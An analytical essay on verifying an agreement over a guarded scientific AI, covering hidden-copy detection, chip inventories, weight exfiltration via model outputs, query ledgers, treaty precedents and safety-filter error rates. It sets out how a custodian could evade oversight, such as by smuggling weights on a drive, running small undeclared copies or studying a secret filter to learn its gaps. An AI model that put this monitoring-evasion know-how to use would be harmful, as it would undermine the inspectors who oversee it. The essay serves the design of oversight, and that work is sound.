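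In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that as violations of AI agreements require less computing power, the search for hidden computers will be the first part of enforcement to fail. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 powerful chips, but may miss smaller ones. The whole declared installation in the example is a tenth of that size.

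Protecting the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it, could stop a copy from getting out. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers a thief who smuggles the weights out inside the model's answers. With checks on those answers, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. A larger installation leaks faster because it sends out more text. Cankaya and colleagues calculate a worst case of under three days for an installation with 200,000 chips.

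Those estimates apply to a thief who has to use the network, but a custodian could carry the weights out on a drive. Weight security constrains the custodian only if the custodian never has a readable copy. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of encrypting the weights so that only monitored chips can decrypt them. This protection would have to begin during training, because nobody could later prove that the custodian had kept no earlier copy. Metering would also be more useful during training, since training a leading model occupies thousands of chips for months.

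### Counting the chips

Inspectors could also track the chips that a copy would need. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible for new chips because few companies make the essential parts. They point to TSMC, ASML and the only three suppliers of high-speed memory.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes comparing sales records with declared computer clusters. Even a classified government project will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. Baker and colleagues would track random samples of chips from factory to destruction.

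Chips already in use are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. It had found the buildings for only 15% of the total, though its search covered just large sites.

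An inventory that accounted for 99.9% of the 20.2 million chips would leave about 20,000 missing, enough to run 2,500 copies of the AI on eight chips each. Baker and colleagues suggest exempting people who own small numbers of chips, to avoid intruding on ordinary users. The exemption suits an agreement about training huge models, but an undeclared copy could run on few enough chips to be exempt.

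There is also an institutional obstacle. When Krawec looked for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools, the criteria were technical difficulty, the need for international cooperation, political support, and how soon anybody could introduce the tool. Krawec discusses three of them in detail:

| IAEA tool | Equivalent for AI | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of open-source information | Public database of news, research, company announcements and chip shipments | High |
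| Voluntary reporting by states | Extra disclosures by AI companies, such as incidents and outside audits | Medium |
| Itemised list of a plant's nuclear material | Confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low |

Krawec considers hardware inventories sound in principle but rates them low because no central body can demand them. A treaty could remove that obstacle. Voluntary reports and news monitoring are more feasible but would do less to reveal a copy of the AI. A guilty custodian would leave the copy out of any report, and a handful of chips in an ordinary building might never appear in the news.

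### Tips from people

People may be the best source of evidence about a copy, as they have often been for secret nuclear sites. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that the IAEA relies on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, which have the spies and satellites it lacks. Baker finds that the early safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared sites, but that the states involved either abandoned their weapons programmes or were found out before they had a bomb. The strongest later systems have no known major failures, though that record can include only violations that somebody discovered.

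Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent approaches to verifying AI agreements. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around all three until researchers have made substantial progress. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work.

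Their success depends partly on how many people know the secret. Suppose each person involved has an independent 2% chance (an invented figure) of reporting the violation within a year. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4. If that many knew, the probability that at least one would report it within the year would be 99.7%, compared with 18% if only ten knew. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that these methods would be reliable against small deployments.

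But besides the few people who run the AI, a weapons project needs scientists, a laboratory and suppliers, any of which might attract an intelligence agency's attention. Investigators might therefore find the laboratory first and learn about the undeclared copy from its staff. Governments could make this more likely by paying for information. Wasil and colleagues cite an American programme that gives people who report financial violations 10–30% of the resulting penalties. After one case against the bank Merrill Lynch, three whistleblowers received a total of $83 million.

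### More assurance exposes more secrets

Each improvement in monitoring also puts more of the custodian's secrets at risk. Daley argues that the fear of spying reinforces itself. A state that fears spying limits what inspectors may collect, which leaves doubt about whether the state is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear. Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, because the same software that finds a violation in a set of records can also extract secrets from it, and inspectors may keep the records until more powerful software is available.

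Daley's main example is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs. The conflict would be greater for a query ledger, because a complete list of a laboratory's questions would reveal what it is working on, where it is stuck, and which ideas it has given up. Even without the text of the questions, the number and timing of entries could show when a project had become urgent.

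Daley proposes that monitoring systems should have "filterability", meaning that they separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected party check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The gateway partly meets this standard because the custodian can confirm that only hashes leave. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks, but Daley notes that this does not show the approach would work against a state.

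Baker and colleagues suggest ways to make stored data less sensitive, such as deleting it after a few days or keeping only a random sample. Both would weaken a ledger. If a team spends 120 days collecting its answers, as in the earlier example, inspectors with a week's records would only ever see a small part of the project. A 1% sample would probably include about 100 of the consultation's 10,000 entries, but might omit the ones that show how the others fit together. A better compromise might be to keep the full record in encrypted form for years and open only the parts needed for an investigation.

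Baker concludes from a study of nuclear treaties that secrecy need not prevent AI agreements if researchers first develop ways to inspect chips without exposing their users' data. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. This gives some reason for optimism, but Baker's conclusion concerns rules on training large models, and disclosing the location of a missile base reveals much less than disclosing the contents of a research programme.

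All the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. For example, safeguards covered only research reactors before they expanded to all of a state's nuclear facilities. Baker therefore recommends starting with an incomplete system that governments can extend quickly once they have the political will. Daley also wants joint technical tests before negotiating positions become fixed. Scientists spent two decades developing methods for the later nuclear test-ban treaty, and Daley warns that AI cannot wait that long. A custodian could take a first step now by regularly sending an outside body a hash of its logs. The hashes would not reveal the custodian's questions, and they would prevent it from rewriting the logs later without detection, though they would not prove that the logs were complete.

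## Could the records separate weapons work from ordinary research?

Even if the query ledger were complete and no copy of the AI were running elsewhere, inspectors would still have to work out which queries were for weapons work.

Nuclear inspectors rarely have to separate weapons work from ordinary research. If 8 kg of plutonium is missing from a store, the loss is suspicious wherever the plutonium went, because legitimate projects don't need unaccounted-for plutonium. But a scientific answer from an AI stays in the records however people use it, and the same answer can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples of how alike good and bad research can look. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated the parts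 of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

### Treaties that define the offence by purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, defines what it bans by purpose rather than by substance. Its members may not develop, produce or keep biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A laboratory may therefore hold anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The rule also covers agents discovered after it was written.

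The convention has no inspectors. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) recounts that negotiations on a legally binding protocol to strengthen it began in the 1990s and stopped in 2001. The United States rejected the draft that year, arguing that inspections would miss cheats while exposing biodefence and commercial secrets. Inspection is difficult partly because microbes multiply, so a state can grow a large stock from a tiny sample, and because a vaccine plant has much of the equipment that a weapons programme would need. The Soviet Union joined the convention and still ran a huge secret weapons programme, partly behind a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

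The working group on strengthening the convention is due to hold its last session on 7–11 December 2026. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by late August its members had agreed on 93.5% of the draft report, at least informally. Even full agreement would be a modest step, because the verification passages they were still negotiating concern what future discussions of verification might cover. The group decides by consensus, and Italy's ambassador warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

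The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also has a purpose test. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Chlorine isn't on any of the treaty's lists, because water companies and many factories need it, but a government that drops it on a town has still used a chemical weapon.

Unlike the biological convention, this treaty adds quantity thresholds and inspections to the purpose test. It sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, each with different thresholds. A state must declare any research laboratory that makes more than 100 g a year of chemicals on the strictest list, which includes the nerve agent sarin. The thresholds are far higher for phosgene, a First World War weapon that is now a raw material for plastics. The state must declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes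 of it a year, and inspectors can routinely visit those that make more than 200 tonnes.

These thresholds determine who has to submit a declaration and whom inspectors visit. The offence itself depends on purpose, so a kilogram of phosgene meant for a bomb is illegal, while 10,000 tonnes meant for plastics are legal. An AI agreement could likewise define misuse by purpose and use a rough count of answers on sensitive topics to decide when the custodian owes an explanation. The available units measure danger poorly, but a badly chosen count would then waste inspectors' time without convicting anyone.

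### When nobody knows the purpose

Inspectors can rarely prove intent, so the IAEA also counts removal of nuclear material "for purposes unknown" as diversion. The first paragraph of its template agreement mentions only nuclear weapons and other explosive devices, but paragraph 28 adds the phrase. Myron Kratzer played a leading part in developing the template and pushed for the addition, according to *For purposes unknown* (2025), a blog post by one of his colleagues.

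The post concludes from this that inspectors can report a diversion as soon as they find material missing. In June 2025, for example, an Iranian general announced that Iran had moved all its enriched material to secure locations before the Israeli attacks. The post suggests this sounded like diversion for purposes unknown, and proposes sending inspectors to the enrichment plant at Fordow to see whether the uranium cylinders were gone.

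Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, is more cautious. He agrees that the phrase spares the agency an unrealistic standard of proof, since inspectors are unlikely ever to find a finished weapon, but he says the Board of Governors cannot treat an unknown purpose as proof of diversion. International fact-finding normally uses the balance of probabilities, so before finding diversion the Board would have to seriously investigate any reasonable explanation from the state and conclude that diversion was more likely than not. If a state prevents the agency from checking by refusing to cooperate, the Board can also find it in non-compliance without deciding whether diversion happened.

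The two accounts mostly concern different stages. Inspectors can report missing material without a theory about motive, and the Board then judges the state's explanation. Carlson similarly says that when a state fails to declare material or activities, the starting presumption is that the failure may be part of a diversion, and the state has to show otherwise. States sometimes succeed. The Board considered undeclared nuclear work in South Korea and Egypt very serious but did not find either country in non-compliance. Carlson attributes both cases to problems such as poor training and weak regulation.

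"Purposes unknown" can't apply to AI unchanged, because answers never go missing from a complete ledger. An agreement would have to require something else whose absence inspectors could notice, most obviously an explanation.

### A declared project for every question

Before a team began a line of questions, the custodian would register a project. The entry would list the team, its laboratory, the purpose, the subjects the team expected to cover, and an end date. Every question would carry the project's number. If a line of questions matched no project, or strayed far from its declared project, inspectors could open an inquiry without alleging weapons work.

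The closest nuclear precedent is misuse, which the IAEA's 2022 glossary distinguishes from diversion. In states with comprehensive agreements, misuse means the undeclared production, processing or use of nuclear material at a declared site. The glossary's example is a state that puts undeclared uranium into a safeguarded reactor and removes it once some has turned into plutonium. Inspectors don't have to show what the plutonium was for, because the state should have declared its production.

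A register's usefulness would depend on how often honest scientists strayed from their declarations. Suppose a custodian's teams pursue 2,000 lines of questions a month, and 2% of these stray outside the declared projects out of ordinary curiosity. Inspectors would open 40 inquiries a month into innocent work, which would occupy two inspectors if each inquiry took one working day. At 20%, which is quite possible in exploratory research, the work would need 20 inspectors. Scientists would also soon learn to declare projects so broad that nothing fell outside them. A project called "pandemic preparedness", for example, could cover almost any question about viruses.

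The chemical convention's test of types and quantities suggests a partial remedy. Inspectors could ask whether the subject and depth of a team's questions fit its stated purpose, and reject declarations too vague to test. Exempting small amounts of use would also reduce the inspectors' workload. The IAEA lets states exempt limited amounts of nuclear material, but safeguards apply again if a state processes or stores the exempted material together with safeguarded material. An AI agreement could similarly ignore a scientist's stray question unless it later proved to be connected to other questions.

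A custodian could still lie by registering weapons work as vaccine research, but the false entry would be a specific, dated claim that inspectors could check against evidence outside the ledger. A real vaccine project hires clinicians, applies to regulators and eventually produces trial results. Keeping up the pretence for years would cost money and involve more people who might reveal it.

A government custodian would probably want to keep the purposes of some projects secret. If it could do so freely, it would put any weapons work among those projects. The parties might have to bar classified projects from the most sensitive topics, or let a few inspectors with security clearance examine those projects.

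Companies have begun to build something like part of this system. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to several Anthropic models with looser restrictions on biology. A register would also have to record what each approved scientist was working on, because approving people isn't enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in its analysis of cyber risks, lists stolen accounts and use outside an approved scope as dangers even among trusted users.

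### A hundred answers in a million

Inspectors at a busy installation could not read everything, even if every project were declared. Suppose the AI gives 1,000,000 answers a month, 100 of which help with weapons work, and an automatic filter detects 95% of those 100 but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 95 real cases and about 1,000 harmless answers, so only about 9% of its flags would be correct. Most of the flags would be false because harmless answers outnumber the weapons-related ones by about 10,000 to 1.

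If each flagged answer takes 20 minutes to read, the month's flags would take 365 hours, or the full-time work of a little over two people. That is manageable, but inspectors couldn't infer much from the number of flags, because a custodian with no weapons work would also produce about 1,000. A small change in the false alarm rate could mislead them, as a badly calibrated scale can in a plutonium plant. If the rate rose from 0.1% to 0.11%, perhaps because several teams had started studying a new virus, an innocent custodian would produce 1,100 flags, slightly more than the guilty one.

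Inspectors could also read answers at random. If each answer had a 1% chance of review, they would read about 10,000 a month. Their chance of seeing at least one of the 100 weapons answers would be 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. With only ten weapons answers, that chance would fall to about 10%, whereas the filter would probably flag nine or ten of them.

Random review is therefore a poor way to find rare misuse, but it doesn't depend on the filter. If the weapons team's questions resemble nothing the filter has learned to recognise, it could miss all 100 answers. Random review would still have a 63% chance of putting at least one in front of a human reader, who would then have to recognise it as weapons work. Reading a sample of unflagged answers would also help inspectors estimate how much the filter misses.

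### Error rates of the companies' filters

AI companies have published error rates for filters that protect against outside users. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of its filter blocked 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have got past the model's own training, but also made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes the newer version, notes that these extra refusals made the first version less practical.

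In the newer version, a probe that uses very little compute reads the model's internal signals during every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a more thorough second stage. UNU's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent* puts the share passed on at about 5.5%. Over a month of real traffic, the whole system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to defeat it and found one high-risk vulnerability. That result can't be converted into a detection probability, because a single vulnerability could let many answers through.

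For biology, OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-5.6 that its safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts from testers who attempted six tasks standing in for the development of new biological threats. It describes this as an early result. The company also publishes how often its models, without any separate filter, respond correctly to biology test prompts:

| Model | Safe response to the most severe prompts | Safe response to dual-use prompts | Harmless prompts refused |
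|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 92.6% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 1.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol refuses far fewer harmless prompts than GPT-5.5, but a slightly larger share of its responses are unsafe. GPT-6 Astra gives far fewer unsafe responses than either model, but refuses twice as many harmless prompts as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The choice of false alarm rate makes a large difference to the earlier illustration. The next table keeps the 95% detection rate and uses the published refusal rates as false alarm rates:

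| Source of the rate | False alarm rate | False alarms in a million answers | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, biology test prompts | 2.2% | 22,000 | 0.4% |
| Anthropic's first filter, ordinary traffic | 0.38% | 3,800 | 2.4% |
| Anthropic's newer filter, ordinary traffic | 0.05% | 500 | 16% |

A guarded scientific AI would probably do worse than the last row suggests. Most people who use a general chatbot never ask about anything close to a weapon, so a filter can pass their questions easily. A custodian's virologists would routinely ask questions that resemble weapons work, which are harder for a filter to classify.

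Anthropic's experience with its model Claude Fable 5 shows how hard it is to separate weapons work from ordinary research. At launch, the company diverted almost all biology queries to a less capable model. In August 2026 it retrained the filter and reduced these diversions by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday questions about health and education. But the filter still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for their research. Blocking a whole field is a reasonable precaution for a product with millions of users, but a guarded scientific AI would exist largely to answer such questions. If inspectors used a filter that flagged all of virology, it would flag most of a virology team's work.

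The published detection rates also come from tests against outsiders. A custodian knows its own system far better than outsiders do, and its experts have legitimate reasons to ask advanced questions. Inspectors would at least have more time than a company screening its users, because they don't have to decide within a second whether to release an answer. They could rerun suspicious entries on the declared model, apply their own probe to its internal signals, and ask the team for an explanation.

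### Reading a whole project

A harmful project can consist of questions that each look harmless. OpenAI makes a related point about biology in its system cards. It worries less about a single answer getting past one layer of defence, because someone trying to make a weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help with many steps.

More context seems to help filters. Anthropic found that judging each question together with its answer, instead of separately, cut successful attacks by more than half, though this check used 50% more computing power. Inspectors with a complete ledger could judge everything a team had asked over several months together in the same way.

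Weak evidence becomes much more useful when inspectors add it up by project. Suppose the million answers come from 10,000 projects with 100 answers each, and one project is weapons work. A faint warning sign appears in 2% of ordinary answers and 10% of the weapons project's answers. Inspectors who read every answer with the sign would read about 20,000 a month to find ten from the weapons project. If they examined only projects with at least seven such answers, they would examine about 41 ordinary projects and have an 88% chance of examining the weapons project.

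This calculation assumes that the sign appears at random in honest work, but some honest teams would show it constantly because of their subject. Inspectors would therefore have to compare each project with similar ones and with its own past. Because the custodian assigns the project numbers, inspectors would also need to group questions by team, laboratory and subject.

The review must also cover the whole period in which a team collects answers. Inspectors could keep a running total for each project, as nuclear statisticians do to detect slow losses. They could also check whether the team's questions still matched the declaration. If a vaccine team gradually stopped asking about immunity, the custodian might have to give a new explanation, even though no single month looked odd.

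Project review is least useful against an expert team that needs only one answer, because there may be no pattern to find. In that case, the filter and the deadline for detection would matter more.

### Who should read the questions?

AI companies now monitor their own users. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes using automated systems and human reviewers to detect misuse. The company can suspend an account, investigate the user further and, in egregious cases, notify the police. But if the custodian is the suspect, its reviewers would have to report their own employer. Outside inspectors would also need their own filter, and they would have to keep it secret, because a custodian that could study the filter would learn what it misses.

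But outside reviewers would gain dangerous knowledge by reading the most sensitive answers in the ledger. For example, if each of 20 reviewers had an independent 0.5% chance of leaking something serious in a year, the chance of at least one such leak would be about 10%. With five reviewers, it would be about 2.5%.

OpenAI already limits who sees such material. It doesn't publish the details of its biological threat scenarios, because they could help an attacker, but it has shared some of them with selected third parties. While preparing for more dangerous models, it also held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders. So a company can consult small groups of outside specialists. But OpenAI chose these specialists itself, and a custodian under suspicion could not be allowed to choose its own reviewers.

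To limit leaks, software could read the whole ledger and show people as little as possible. Dividing the ledger so that no reviewer sees a whole project would also limit leaks, but it might work less well because reviewers couldn't notice how harmless-looking questions fit together. Chemical weapons inspections offer a precedent for the software approach, because inspectors can set their analytical instruments to report only chemicals relevant to the treaty and conceal the rest of a company's chemistry. For an AI, a first reviewer might see only a project's declaration and a count of its questions by topic. If the two didn't match, a small cleared team could decrypt the text on a computer that both sides guard.

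Bengio and his colleagues propose a guardrail in which a second instance of the AI estimates the risk of harm. This guardrail might be better suited to separating weapons work from ordinary research in the records than to its original purpose. A custodian could not bypass it if inspectors ran it afterwards on the sealed ledger. The AI's lack of memory would also matter less, because inspectors could include a project's entire record in a single question. They would need an instance that the custodian had not tampered with, and that instance would also need guarding.

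Software could only rank the projects, so people would still have to decide what to do about them. If the custodian is a government, specialists from rival states would be the most motivated reviewers, but the custodian would be least willing to admit them. A five-member panel could balance the two sides. For instance, the custodian's government might choose two members and the other parties two, with the fifth acceptable to both. If any two members could open an inquiry but a finding of misuse took four votes, the custodian's members could not block an inquiry, and its rivals' members could not reach a finding by themselves. The rivals could still open inquiries just to harass the custodian or learn its secrets, so the agreement might have to limit how many they could start each year.
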